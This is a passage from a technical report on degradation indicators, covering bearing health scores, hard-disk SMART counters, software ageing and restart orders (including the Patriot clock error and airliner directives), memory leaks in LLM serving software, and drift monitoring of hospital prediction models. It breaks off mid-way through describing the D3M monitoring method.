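An indicator's direction near failure also matters more than its average trend. For one PRONOSTIA bearing, the indicator from Tefera and colleagues' ordinary autoencoder scored −0.73 on trendability, far better than the −0.09 from their constrained version. But as the bearing neared failure, the ordinary indicator moved back towards "healthy", while the constrained one correctly fell.

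Smoothing tends to raise the scores but delays the warning. Coble and Hines recommend smoothing real data before counting steps, because noise otherwise obscures the trend. But suppose an indicator jumps from 1 to 2, the threshold is 1.8, and the operator averages the last ten readings. The average reaches the threshold only at the eighth reading after the jump. That takes about 80 seconds on PRONOSTIA, but eight months for a machine checked monthly. Some smoothing methods also use later readings to adjust earlier ones, which is possible only after the fact. A fair test would therefore smooth the data using only past readings and count the delay against the indicator.

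Some settings can also raise an indicator's scores while making it less useful. Bonsergent-Brachet and colleagues found that describing the torque in more dimensions raised their overall score. But the indicator then reached its maximum too early and stopped tracking further damage, so they kept the lower-scoring version. Muñoz Guitiérrez and Wotawa found a trade-off between monotonicity and accuracy in forecasting remaining life.

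The datasets limit what the scores can show. PRONOSTIA defines failure by vibration strength, so peak vibration at failure will be similar across bearings almost by definition. Every bearing in a run-to-failure dataset fails, so there are no long-lived healthy bearings on which to count false alarms. The robot study, by contrast, had 16 robots without documented faults for comparison.

XJTU-SY also has only five bearings per operating condition, too few for a precise score on prognosability or on trendability across machines. If values at failure are normally distributed, a prognosability of 0.88 measured on five bearings is compatible with true values from about 0.69 to 0.93. Pooling all 15 bearings would give a larger sample but mix three combinations of load and speed.

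None of the four scores measures lead time. Many researchers divide each run into stages such as healthy, worn and failing, but stages identified from the complete record do not measure it either. *When Linear RUL Labels Disagree with Vibration Degradation* identifies them this way, after the bearing has failed. The resulting labels are useful for training a model, but they do not show when an engineer watching the bearing could first have recognised the damage.

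### Another load, another rig

An indicator tuned at one load can fail at another because load and speed change the vibration of even a healthy bearing. Choo and colleagues tried to correct for this on the XJTU-SY data. They trained a model on bearings from one operating condition to follow a curve based on the share of each bearing's life that had passed. They also gave it recordings from a new condition, without that curve, and trained it to represent similar stages of wear in similar ways. Then they tested it on six other bearings from the new conditions.

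The table compares its average scores with those of the best model trained and tested under the same condition. The combined score gives monotonicity a weight of 0.4 and the other two 0.3 each.

| Score | Same condition | Transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Correlation with time | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Combined | 0.66 | 0.76 |

The improvement is entirely in robustness. The transferred indicator was smoother but followed the bearing's life no more closely, which is still a respectable result for a change of load. The two models also differ in design and training data, so the table does not isolate the effect of transfer.

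The method did better on compressors from South Korean military cooling systems, where the transferred indicator's correlation with time was between 0.83 and 0.87, compared with 0.17 to 0.72 for models trained on the same type of compressor. In both cases, however, the model needed complete run-to-failure recordings from the new condition, which an operator whose machine has just moved to a new load would not have.

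Sun and colleagues also applied an indicator trained on PRONOSTIA to a different type of bearing on another rig. Its combined score was 0.65, slightly above its 0.64 on the PRONOSTIA bearing at 4.0 kN. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single bearing. They also used information that an operator would not have while the bearing was still running. They chose the failure thresholds for forecasting remaining life after seeing the results, using 0.75 for PRONOSTIA and 0.9 for the new rig, and they rescaled the new bearing's indicator using its record up to the end of its life.

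Conditions in service vary more than those in any of these tests. Muñoz Guitiérrez and Wotawa are interested in electric vehicles, where speed and load change constantly, but most knowledge of bearing faults comes from steady running. A rig that overloads correctly fitted bearings also tends to produce fatigue damage, and may reveal little about bearings that fail because of dirty lubricant or poor installation.

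Fink, Nejjar and colleagues (2025), in *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back*, warn that maintenance, sudden shocks and changes in operation can all break the assumption that an indicator moves in one direction. They found few applications of these methods to real industrial data, and suggest enforcing a steady trend only within periods of similar operation. That still requires someone to notice when the operation has changed. If a factory reprograms one of Bonsergent-Brachet and colleagues' robots for a new task, the old record of healthy movement no longer applies, and the indicator can rise even though nothing has worn out.

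## Computer systems: failing disks and software that degrades as it runs

Researchers can count false alarms in data centres, unlike on bearing test rigs, because operators monitor huge numbers of hard disks in ordinary service and most of them stay healthy. The disks have built-in indicators, but in the best-known study the strongest of these gave no warning before more than half of the failures.

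Software ages differently from disks because errors build up while a program runs and a restart clears them. Some of these failures can be predicted almost to the hour, but in 1991 the US Army did not predict one in time to stop a missile that killed 28 soldiers.

### The counters inside a disk

A hard disk stores data in small areas called sectors on spinning magnetic platters. Nearly all disks record counts of their own faults under a standard called SMART (Self-Monitoring, Analysis and Reporting Technology), and the computer can read these counts at any time.

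In *Failure Trends in a Large Disk Drive Population* (2007), Pinheiro, Weber and Barroso tested the counters on more than 100,000 consumer-grade disks in Google's servers, using data from December 2005 to August 2006. For each counter, they looked for the lowest count at which a disk became at least ten times as likely to fail within 60 days as a disk with a count of zero. For four counters, that count was one.

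| Counter | What it counts | Disks with at least one | Risk of failure within 60 days, compared with a count of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan errors | Errors the disk finds when checking its surface in the background | Under 2% | 39 times |
| Reallocations | Damaged sectors the disk has swapped for spare ones | About 9% | 14 times |
| Offline reallocations | Swaps that followed a background check | About 4% | 21 times |
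| Probational counts | Suspect sectors that may recover or need swapping | About 2% | 16 times |

The study avoids a problem with the PRONOSTIA bearing data, where vibration was both the indicator and the definition of failure. Google counted a disk as failed when technicians replaced it during a repair, and the technicians did not use these counters to diagnose faults at the time. The correlation therefore can't come from technicians replacing disks because of the counter readings.

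A disk can be many times more likely to fail than others and still be unlikely to fail soon. If disks without scan errors fail at a rate of 2% a year, about 0.33% of them fail in 60 days, so a disk 39 times as likely to fail has a 13% chance of failing in that time. In Google's data, a little over 70% of disks survived eight months after their first scan error, and about 85% survived that long after their first reallocation.

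The bigger weakness is that the four counters missed most failures, reading zero on over 56% of the failed disks. Even after Pinheiro and colleagues added every other SMART measurement except temperature, 36% of the failed disks showed no warning sign. The extra measurements were also poor at separating bad disks from good ones, since one of them, the seek error rate, was above zero on more than 72% of all disks. Temperature helped little, because failure rates rose with heat only at the top of the temperature range and among older disks.

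Some of the misses may have involved sound disks, since a faulty cable or controller can make a disk appear to fail. Pinheiro and colleagues cite a study in which manufacturers found no defect in 15 to 60% of the disks that users had returned as failed. Even if a quarter of the disks Google replaced were sound, and none of those had shown a signal, 41% of the genuine failures would still have occurred without one.

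Combining the counters in a statistical model had not solved the problem either. Two earlier research groups had built models that caught up to 30% of failures while flagging about 0.2% of healthy disks. Because healthy disks vastly outnumber failing ones, even that low rate produced many false alarms. For every 100 disks that failed, the models gave up to 30 correct warnings and, according to Pinheiro and colleagues, 20 to 43 false ones.

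Disks have changed a great deal since then, and recent fleets fail less often than many of Google's did. Backblaze (2026), a cloud storage company that publishes its failure data, reported an annual failure rate of 1.36% for 344,196 disks in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Cloud storage company releases its 2025 hard drive reliability report* gives the underlying figures, 4,317 failures in 115.6 million days of disk operation. Google's rates ranged from 1.7% for disks in their first year to over 8.6% for three-year-old disks, though much of that difference came from the models Google had bought each year. The definition of failure remains unsettled, and Backblaze (2025) discussed it in part of a quarterly report.

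These rates are lagging indicators. They help an operator decide how many spare disks to buy and which models to avoid, but not which disk to replace this week.

### What a flag is worth

When failures are rare, an indicator can flag more healthy disks than failing ones, even if it flags only a small share of the healthy disks. Suppose 200 of an operator's 10,000 disks fail in a year. An indicator flags 88 of those 200, or 44%, which is the most that Google's four counters could have caught. It also flags 98 of the 9,800 healthy disks, or 1%.

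| | Fail within the year | Stay healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 88 | 98 | 186 |
| Not flagged | 112 | 9,702 | 9,814 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the flagged disks, 88 / 186, or 47%, fail. The other 112 failures come unannounced.

The assumed false alarm rate of 1% is optimistic. In Google's fleet, 9% of disks had at least one reallocation. If the operator flagged every such disk, it would flag about 900 in 10,000, and at most 88 of those flags could be correct.

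The share of flagged disks that fail also depends on the overall failure rate. At Backblaze's rate of 1.36%, the same indicator would catch about 60 of the 136 failures among 10,000 disks and raise about 99 false alarms, so only 38% of flagged disks would fail. The indicator would still be as good at telling failing disks from healthy ones, but there would be fewer failing disks.

An indicator like this can suit a data centre that keeps several copies of its data. Replacing all 186 flagged disks prevents 88 unplanned failures, which saves money if an unplanned failure costs more than about 2.1 times as much as a planned replacement. The copies protect the data when the other 112 disks fail.

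Checking the counters is much less useful for a single disk whose failure would stop something critical. Clean counters lower the operator's estimated chance of failure within a year from 2% to 112 / 9,814, or about 1.1%. A second disk with the same data would help far more. If technicians can replace a failed disk and restore its data within a day, the chance that one disk fails in a given year and the other fails during that day is about two in a million.

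That figure assumes that the two disks fail independently. Failure rates vary with manufacturer, model and manufacture date, so two disks from one bad batch are riskier. Even so, Pinheiro and colleagues reasonably concluded that SMART data are better for predicting failures across a large fleet than in individual disks.

### Errors that build up while a program runs

The state of a program changes as it runs, even though its code does not wear out. The program may reserve memory for a task and never release it, which engineers call a memory leak. It may also fail to release files it has locked, or accumulate tiny rounding errors until they become significant. *A Methodology for Detection and Estimation of Software Aging* (Garg, van Moorsel and colleagues, 1998) calls this build-up of errors software ageing. It can slow a program down and eventually make it crash or hang.

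For software, the relevant age is usually the time since the last restart. A ten-year-old program that started this morning may be in better condition than a new one that has run for a month.

The standard remedy is software rejuvenation, defined in *Software rejuvenation* (Huang, Kintala and colleagues, 1995) as shutting a program down in an orderly way and immediately restarting it in a clean state. Huang and colleagues tried it at the American telephone company AT&T, including on a system that collected billing data. For a server meant to run permanently, they recommend restarting when it is least busy. A long calculation can restart from a saved intermediate point.

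Periodic restarts help only if a program grows more likely to fail the longer it runs. If crashes come at a constant rate, scheduled restarts add interruptions without preventing any crashes. Airlines similarly found that engine overhauls did little for parts that had no wear-out age. *A workload-based analysis of software aging, and rejuvenation* proves, for a mathematical model, that the failure rate rises as leaks accumulate but settles at a constant level without them.

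### A clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot missile battery meant to protect the area never engaged the Scud. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the US Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office, traced the failure to a rounding error.

After the Patriot's radar detects a possible Scud, the computer uses the Scud's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will be next. The computer then processes signals only from the range gate, a small region around that point.

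The system's clock counted tenths of a second since the last restart as a whole number, and the computer converted that count to seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, much as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer's registers could hold only 24 bits. The converted time therefore fell short by about 0.000000095 seconds for each tenth counted, calculated from GAO's figures. After 100 hours, the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths and the error had reached a third of a second.

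| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The shifts in the table are for a missile flying at about 2 kilometres a second. The Patriot's designers had planned for slower aircraft and cruise missiles, and expected a battery to run for only a few hours before moving. At Dhahran, the battery had been running in one place for over 100 hours.

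The Army had a usable warning two weeks earlier. Israeli crews ran data recorders on their Patriots, and on 11 February the Army's Patriot office received their finding that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. Because the error grows in proportion to running time, the limit follows from one line of arithmetic:

8 hours × 50 / 20 = 20 hours.

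Army officials did not do this calculation. They assumed that other crews were not running their systems for eight hours or more at a time. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long was too long. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

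Running time was a nearly perfect indicator for the Patriot because it alone determined the clock error, though it is a poor indicator for a bearing. A crew given a limit in hours could have used a watch to tell when to restart the system. Restarting took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so a restart every eight hours would have taken at most four and a half minutes a day.

US commanders also had portable data recorders but chose not to use them because they feared the recorders could shut the system down. Their caution was understandable in wartime, but it left the Army dependent on another country's measurements.

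### Forecasting when memory will run out

Most software ageing is less regular than the Patriot's clock. Free memory goes up and down with the workload, so an engineer first needs to check whether it is falling over time. The usual tool is the Mann-Kendall test, which compares every reading with every later one. It adds 1 if the later reading is higher and subtracts 1 if it is lower. Without a trend, the total should be near zero.

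Suppose a server has 100, 98, 99, 95 and 94 megabytes (MB) of free memory on five successive days. These readings form ten pairs. The later reading is lower in nine pairs and higher in one, so counting each fall as −1 and each rise as +1 gives a total of −8. If the readings had come in random order, a total at least that far from zero would occur about 8% of the time. This suggests a decline but doesn't meet the usual 5% standard, so the engineer should collect more data.

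Sen's slope then estimates how fast free memory is falling. The engineer calculates the daily change for each of the ten pairs and takes the median, which is −1.5 MB a day. At that rate, the remaining 94 MB would last about 63 days. A few extreme readings affect the median less than they would affect an ordinary fitted line.

Garg and colleagues applied these methods to Unix computers at Duke University, taking readings every 15 minutes for about 53 days. Usage followed a daily cycle, so they used a version of the test that compares each reading only with others from the same point in the cycle. They published forecasts for three machines.

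| Machine | Free memory at start (KB) | Change per day (KB) | Estimated time to exhaustion (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rossby | 40,814 | −252 | 162 |
| Velum | 63,276 | −188 | 337 |
| Jefferson | 67,639 | −972 | 70 |

Time to exhaustion is more useful than the slope for deciding which resource to monitor. On Rossby, use of swap space (disk space that stands in for memory) was growing by 267 KB a day, slightly faster than free memory was shrinking, but there was enough swap space to last 1,023 days.

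The study did not really test the forecasts, because none of the three machines failed during the 53 days and the shortest forecast was 70 days. Four other machines had 12 outages between them. One, Datc6, went down four times, each time within six hours of a failure on a file server called Lincoln, so a trend in Datc6's own memory might have given no warning. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates did not fully explain the actual failures, partly because sudden surges in demand can exhaust a resource long before a slow trend does. The estimates also assume a constant rate of loss, as straight-line corrosion forecasts do.

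Testing too many closely spaced readings can also produce false trends. The test is designed for independent readings, but memory use barely changes in five seconds, so thousands of readings contain far less information than the same number of independent ones. If neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.99, a common correction divides the number of readings by (1 + 0.99) / (1 − 0.99) = 199. A day and a half of readings at five-second intervals then counts as about 130 independent readings instead of 25,920.

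### Choosing when to restart

The estimated time to exhaustion is an upper limit on the time between restarts. For Jefferson, the estimate is 70 days, or 67 if the slope is at the faster end of its 95% confidence interval. A sensible operator would restart well before then, because a machine can become slow or unstable before its memory runs out.

Restarting too often can cause more downtime than the crashes it prevents. Suppose a server would crash every 70 days, each crash takes four hours to fix, and a planned restart takes five minutes. Over 70 days, restarting every 30 days causes about 12 minutes of downtime, compared with 240 minutes for the crash, while restarting every day causes 350 minutes. Huang and colleagues derived general conditions for when restarting is worthwhile, and *A comprehensive model for software rejuvenation* builds a model from measured workload and resource use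 to find the best times to restart.

If a crash could injure someone, the operator should base the restart interval on the shortest plausible time to failure rather than on downtime. Operators should also keep the memory readings from before each restart. Otherwise, regular restarts can hide a worsening leak, because the server never runs long enough to crash.

### Restart orders for airliners

Aviation regulators have ordered restarts at fixed intervals for software faults that depend on running time. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued such an order for all Boeing 787s (Federal Register, 2015). Laboratory testing had shown that a software counter in each generator control unit would overflow after 248 days of continuous power. The unit would then switch to a failsafe mode and stop supplying power.

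The 787's four main units all ran the same software, so if someone had switched them on together, they would shut down together. The aircraft should tolerate the failure of one unit, but losing all four would cut all its alternating-current power, even in flight, and the crew could lose control. Spare copies protect data well when disks fail at different times, but they don't protect against a fault that reaches every copy at once.

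The FAA told airlines to switch off the electrical power at least every 120 days, which takes about one hour of work per aircraft. An airline that missed one power-down would reach the next at 240 days, still just within the limit. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) later replaced the restarts with a requirement to install new software.

Airbus had a similar problem with the A350, but found it only after failures in service. Some of the aircraft's electronic systems lost contact with its data network, and analysis showed that this could happen after 149 hours of continuous power. Airlines reported effects ranging from the loss of a backup to the complete loss of a function. European regulators ordered a restart at least every 149 hours from August 2017, and EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2017-0129R1* (2018) let airlines stop once they had installed corrected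 software. The restart interval added no safety margin to any already included in the 149-hour figure.

Monitoring software can age too. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) dealt with a function on the 787 that checks whether flight data are out of date. After 51 days of continuous power, the function could stop working without an alert. If a network switch then failed, both pilots' displays could show an old airspeed or altitude as if it were current. The FAA again ordered regular restarts. Running time was a safer indicator than a warning to the crew, because the warning would have depended on the function that had failed.

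### Ageing in software that serves AI models

A large language model runs inside serving software, which loads the model into memory, receives users' requests and returns the generated text. This software can age even though the model stays the same. Memory readings would not normally reveal a fall in the quality of the answers, which is a different problem.

Santos, in *A comprehensive software aging analysis in LLMs-based systems*, ran three older open models (Pythia, OPT and GPT-Neo) under various workloads, found suspicious trends in memory use, and confirmed them with the Mann-Kendall test. Cotroneo and Cukic (2026), in *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems*, studied systems that run on graphics processors (GPUs), as most large models do. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in six set-ups for 36 hours each. Four used vLLM, a popular open-source serving engine, either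 alone or inside Triton, a more general server from the chip maker NVIDIA. The other two used a basic server built with the PyTorch library.

| Set-up | Growth in the program's private memory (KB per hour) |
|---|---|
| vLLM, newer engine, alone | 1.8 |
| vLLM, newer engine, inside Triton | 5.9 |
| vLLM, older engine, alone | 13 |
| vLLM, older engine, inside Triton | 157 |
| Basic server, overloaded | 31 |
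| Basic server, lightly loaded | 103 |

Memory use rose in all six, and the trends remained statistically significant after corrections for correlated readings and for the roughly 200 trend tests in the study. Cotroneo and Cukic also converted running totals, such as the number of bytes read, into rates, because a total rises even in a healthy program.

Users would have noticed almost nothing, because response times, throughput and the share of dropped requests were nearly flat. The largest change was a rise of about 2% in one engine's typical response time over the 36 hours. Cotroneo and Cukic therefore advise operators to monitor memory inside the serving software as well as these user-facing measures.

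The leaks were also very small. Even the worst would use up only about 110 MB a month, or a gigabyte in roughly nine months. Most operators would probably restart the server for a software update long before then.

All six set-ups ran the same model, yet their leak rates differed by a factor of nearly 90, so the leak is probably in the surrounding software. The basic server leaked faster under a light load than when overloaded, which suggests that running time is a better guide to its condition than the number of requests. But each set-up had only one run, and the older and newer engines came from different releases of vLLM, so the exact rates and the causes of the differences are uncertain.

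Memory use in the older engine inside Triton also grew in jumps, staying flat for long periods and then rising by several megabytes at once. An operator who looked at a few flat hours would have seen no trend, and one who looked at an hour with a jump would have forecast memory exhaustion far too early.

Programs written by AI can also leak memory. Santos, Andrade and Natella (2025), in *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems*, had an AI tool write four web applications, checked that they worked and ran each under heavy load for 50 hours. Memory use rose in all four tests, by about 1.5 gigabytes for a credit card application. Response times increased in two applications but decreased in the other two, including the credit card one. Santos and colleagues caution that a trend alone does not prove ageing, since memory use can rise for harmless reasons, such as a program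 keeping data ready for reuse. A follow-up, *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications* (2026), adds a comparison with human-written programs and concludes that passing functional tests does not show that an application is suitable for long-running use.

None of the six serving set-ups failed during the tests by Cotroneo and Cukic, so nobody knows how much memory one can leak before it slows down or crashes. An operator could find out by running a spare server under load until it fails, as researchers do with bearings. At the leak rates Cotroneo and Cukic measured, that could take months or years, although giving the server less memory would shorten the test.

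## Hospital prediction models: warning of decline before outcomes are known

Hospitals use prediction models to estimate, for example, a patient's risk of dying or of developing a dangerous infection. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, usually stay fixed while it is in service, but its predictions can become less accurate as the hospital around it changes. A restart, which would clear a memory leak, does not restore the accuracy. The most direct way to detect the decline is to compare predictions with patients' outcomes, but these are often known too late. Researchers have therefore looked for warning signs in data that a hospital already has on the day of the prediction.

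### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports that the model had an AUC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

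Wong and colleagues found that the model missed sepsis in 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which it occurred (67%). The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which only 843 (12%) involved sepsis.

This is a poor result, but it doesn't show that the model had aged, because the model may well have been this weak from its first day in service. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the gap to the labels, the true outcomes used to check predictions. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official one and excluded alerts that came after clinicians had intervened.

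The COVID-19 pandemic then changed the patient population within weeks. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems.

| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
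|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |

The share of patients with an alert gave an earlier warning than the number of alerts. After one week the share had risen, but the number had fallen slightly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and were emptying. Those cancellations explain only part of the later surge in the share. If the missing patients had been in hospital and none had triggered an alert, the share would have been 14% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients), compared with the actual 21%.

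The study did not measure accuracy. The remaining patients were sicker on average, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct. The surge was still worth investigating because it showed that the model was working under new conditions and that nurses had more alerts to deal with.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still ran the original, according to Epic's figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). That study compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the original's from 0.65 to 0.84. Earlier tests of the original had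 found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

The new version still raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13 to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a threshold copied from one hospital could be badly wrong at another.

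### Data drift and concept drift

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated. Patients, treatments and standards of care change, and so does how staff measure and record things. For instance, if a hospital starts using a different code for a diagnosis, the model can receive different data for the same patient. New laboratory hardware can have a similar effect, as *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* points out.

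Data drift is a change in the inputs a model receives. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a Toronto hospital where doctors began to order fewer D-dimer tests, which help rule out blood clots. A model that used the results then had less information about some patients.

Concept drift is a change in the relation between the inputs and the correct output. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a COVID-19 mortality model trained before vaccines were available, which would dangerously overestimate the risk once most people were vaccinated. The article classes this as a data shift, but it is concept drift if the model has no information on vaccination, because the same inputs then correspond to a lower risk.

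*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) uses X for the inputs and Y for the true outcome. Data drift in the inputs is a change in P(X), and concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome given the inputs. Either can happen without the other.

Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of dying for every patient aged 65 or over and a 2% risk for every younger patient, and both figures are correct when the hospital installs the model. The table shows what happens to 1,000 patients under two changes.

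| Situation | Aged 65 or over | Under 65 | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At installation | 500 | 500 | 60 | 60 |
| More older patients arrive | 800 | 200 | 84 | 84 |
| A new treatment halves older patients' risk | 500 | 500 | 60 | 35 |

When more older patients arrive, a test on age raises an alarm even though both risk figures are still correct. After the new treatment, the model gives older patients twice their true risk, but the error shows up only in the outcomes because the model's inputs and predictions look the same as they did at installation.

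### What a decline in 91% of cases meant

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tried to find out how often models get worse with time. They took 32 datasets on weather, flight delays, share prices and hospital waiting times, and applied four standard types of model to each: a linear model, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network. That made 128 pairs of model and dataset. They repeatedly trained each model on a year of data ending at a random date and tested it on data from some time later. For each test they calculated

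relative error = mean squared error at the later date / mean squared error at training time.

They reported a decline in 91% of the pairs, or about 116. They counted a pair as declining if its errors got worse as the model aged, but they gave no minimum increase, so the figure includes mild declines as well as severe ones. In a separate analysis, they treated a model as accurate while its relative error stayed below 2. Because the errors are squared, a relative error of 2 means a typical error about 41% larger, such as 14 minutes instead of 10.

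Only four of the 32 datasets came from healthcare, all from outpatient facilities at one hospital. The models trained on them predicted how long patients would wait for an examination, so the 91% is weak evidence about models that predict sepsis or death.

The choice of model mattered a great deal. On one dataset, a neural network worked well for a year and then quickly got worse, while a linear model stayed accurate. Vela and colleagues concluded that drift in the data cannot by itself explain ageing. They are right in the sense that nobody can forecast a model's decline from the data without knowing the model. But apart from chance, a fixed model's average error can change only if the data change. They had excluded datasets with abrupt changes in the predicted quantity, but the remaining datasets could still have drifted gradually or changed in how the inputs related to that quantity.

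### Why accuracy is a lagging indicator

A hospital cannot fully check a prediction of 30-day survival until 30 days have passed, and it then needs enough patients to distinguish a real decline in the model's performance from chance. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests checking such a model against a nearer outcome, such as five-day survival. This would give results 25 days sooner, but it could miss a change that affects only later deaths.

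Labelling outcomes can also take a lot of work. The most trusted way to identify sepsis is for doctors to review each patient's record, which would be impractical for 227,091 visits. Wong, Currey and colleagues instead used automated criteria, which agree imperfectly with doctors' reviews.

A third difficulty is that a useful model can appear to get worse when staff act on its alerts and prevent the predicted outcomes. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 40 of the flagged patients and 20 of the others would deteriorate. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent half of those 40 cases. In the records, 20% of alerts then appear correct instead of 40%, and the model appears to have caught 20 of 40 cases (50%) instead of 40 of 60 (67%).

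Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the measured share of cases caught was off by about 40% of its true value, and the measured share of alerts that were correct was off by about 65%. They propose estimating how many bad outcomes the extra treatment prevented and correcting the figures for them. This worked in their simulations, but a hospital would need a good estimate of the treatment's effect, and it can't test whether it has accounted for everything that influences both treatment and outcome.

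The share of unflagged patients who stay well needs no correction, as long as the model affects treatment only through its alerts. In the example, this share is 98% (880 of 900) whether or not doctors act on the alerts. A fall in it is therefore worth investigating, although it could also mean that patients in general are sicker.

Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. In the 2026 sepsis study, a patient could count as a case only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for microbes. An alert that prompted both orders could therefore help to make the patient count as a case, which would make the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this problem but note that recorded sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the new version came into use. That is only partly reassuring, because alerts from the original version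 could already have influenced the historical rates.

### Checks that need few labels or none

The simplest check compares the inputs of recent patients with those of earlier ones. Its result depends heavily on the number of patients. The patients in the Toronto study had an average age of 67.8, with a standard deviation of 19.6 years. With 50 patients in each sample, the average ages would have to differ by nearly eight years for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 100,000 in each, a difference of about two months would be enough, although a difference that small would hardly affect a prediction. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, which tested three methods on X-rays from the time COVID-19 emerged, also found that detection depended strongly on sample size.

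Testing many inputs separately adds false alarms. The Toronto model had 91 inputs, so at the 5% level about four or five would raise an alarm at every check even if nothing had changed. Researchers often reduce this problem by combining the inputs into a few numbers and testing those.

Another option is to monitor the model's outputs, such as the share of patients it flags. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) describes a breast-screening site where a routine software upgrade to the mammography system altered the contrast and processing of the images. The AI tool's recall rate, the share of women it flagged for further examination, then tripled to nearly 50%. Staff set a new threshold for the upgraded system, and the rate returned to what they expected. The rate was a good indicator here because a real change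 in how many women had cancer could not plausibly explain so large a jump.

Where clinicians also read the images, a hospital can track how often they disagree with the AI. The College gives the example of a rise from 3% to 8% between two audits as a reason to look at the cases. If each audit covered only 100 images, disagreements would have risen from three to eight, which could easily be chance. A disagreement doesn't show who was wrong, but the hospital can send just those few cases to an expert.

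A small labelled sample can test calibration, the match between predicted risks and actual frequencies. Suppose a hospital checks 200 patients whom the model gave a 10% risk of dying. If the model is well calibrated, about 20 deaths are expected, and the number would normally fall between 12 and 28. If the true risk had risen to 15%, the number would exceed 28 only about six times in ten. The test is fairly weak at this sample size, but unlike the label-free checks, it can detect concept drift directly.

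A hospital can also estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. If the model gives its chosen answer a probability of 90% for half the patients and 70% for the rest, it should be right about 80% of the time. A fall in average confidence then suggests a fall in accuracy. But this estimate is reliable only if the model stays calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. After the new treatment in the earlier example, the model would be just as confident as before, so the estimate would not show the fall in accuracy. *TRIAGE* recommends tracking confidence, predicted risks and inputs while labels are unavailable, and periodically testing the model again on newly collected patients.

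### D3M: disagreement among plausible models

Several models can fit the same training data about equally well and still give different answers for unfamiliar patients. Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), from Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, uses this as a warning sign. It has three steps:

1. **Train.** Developers build a neural network with a Bayesian last layer, which gives a range of plausible scores for each patient instead of a single score. The model's official prediction is the answer with the highest average probability across that range.
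2. **Calibrate.** They draw a random batch of patients from the original population whom the model did not see in training. For this batch they sample many alternative sets of predictions from the plausible scores. They calculate how often each set differs from the official predictions and keep the highest rate. Repeating this for many batches shows which values are normal.
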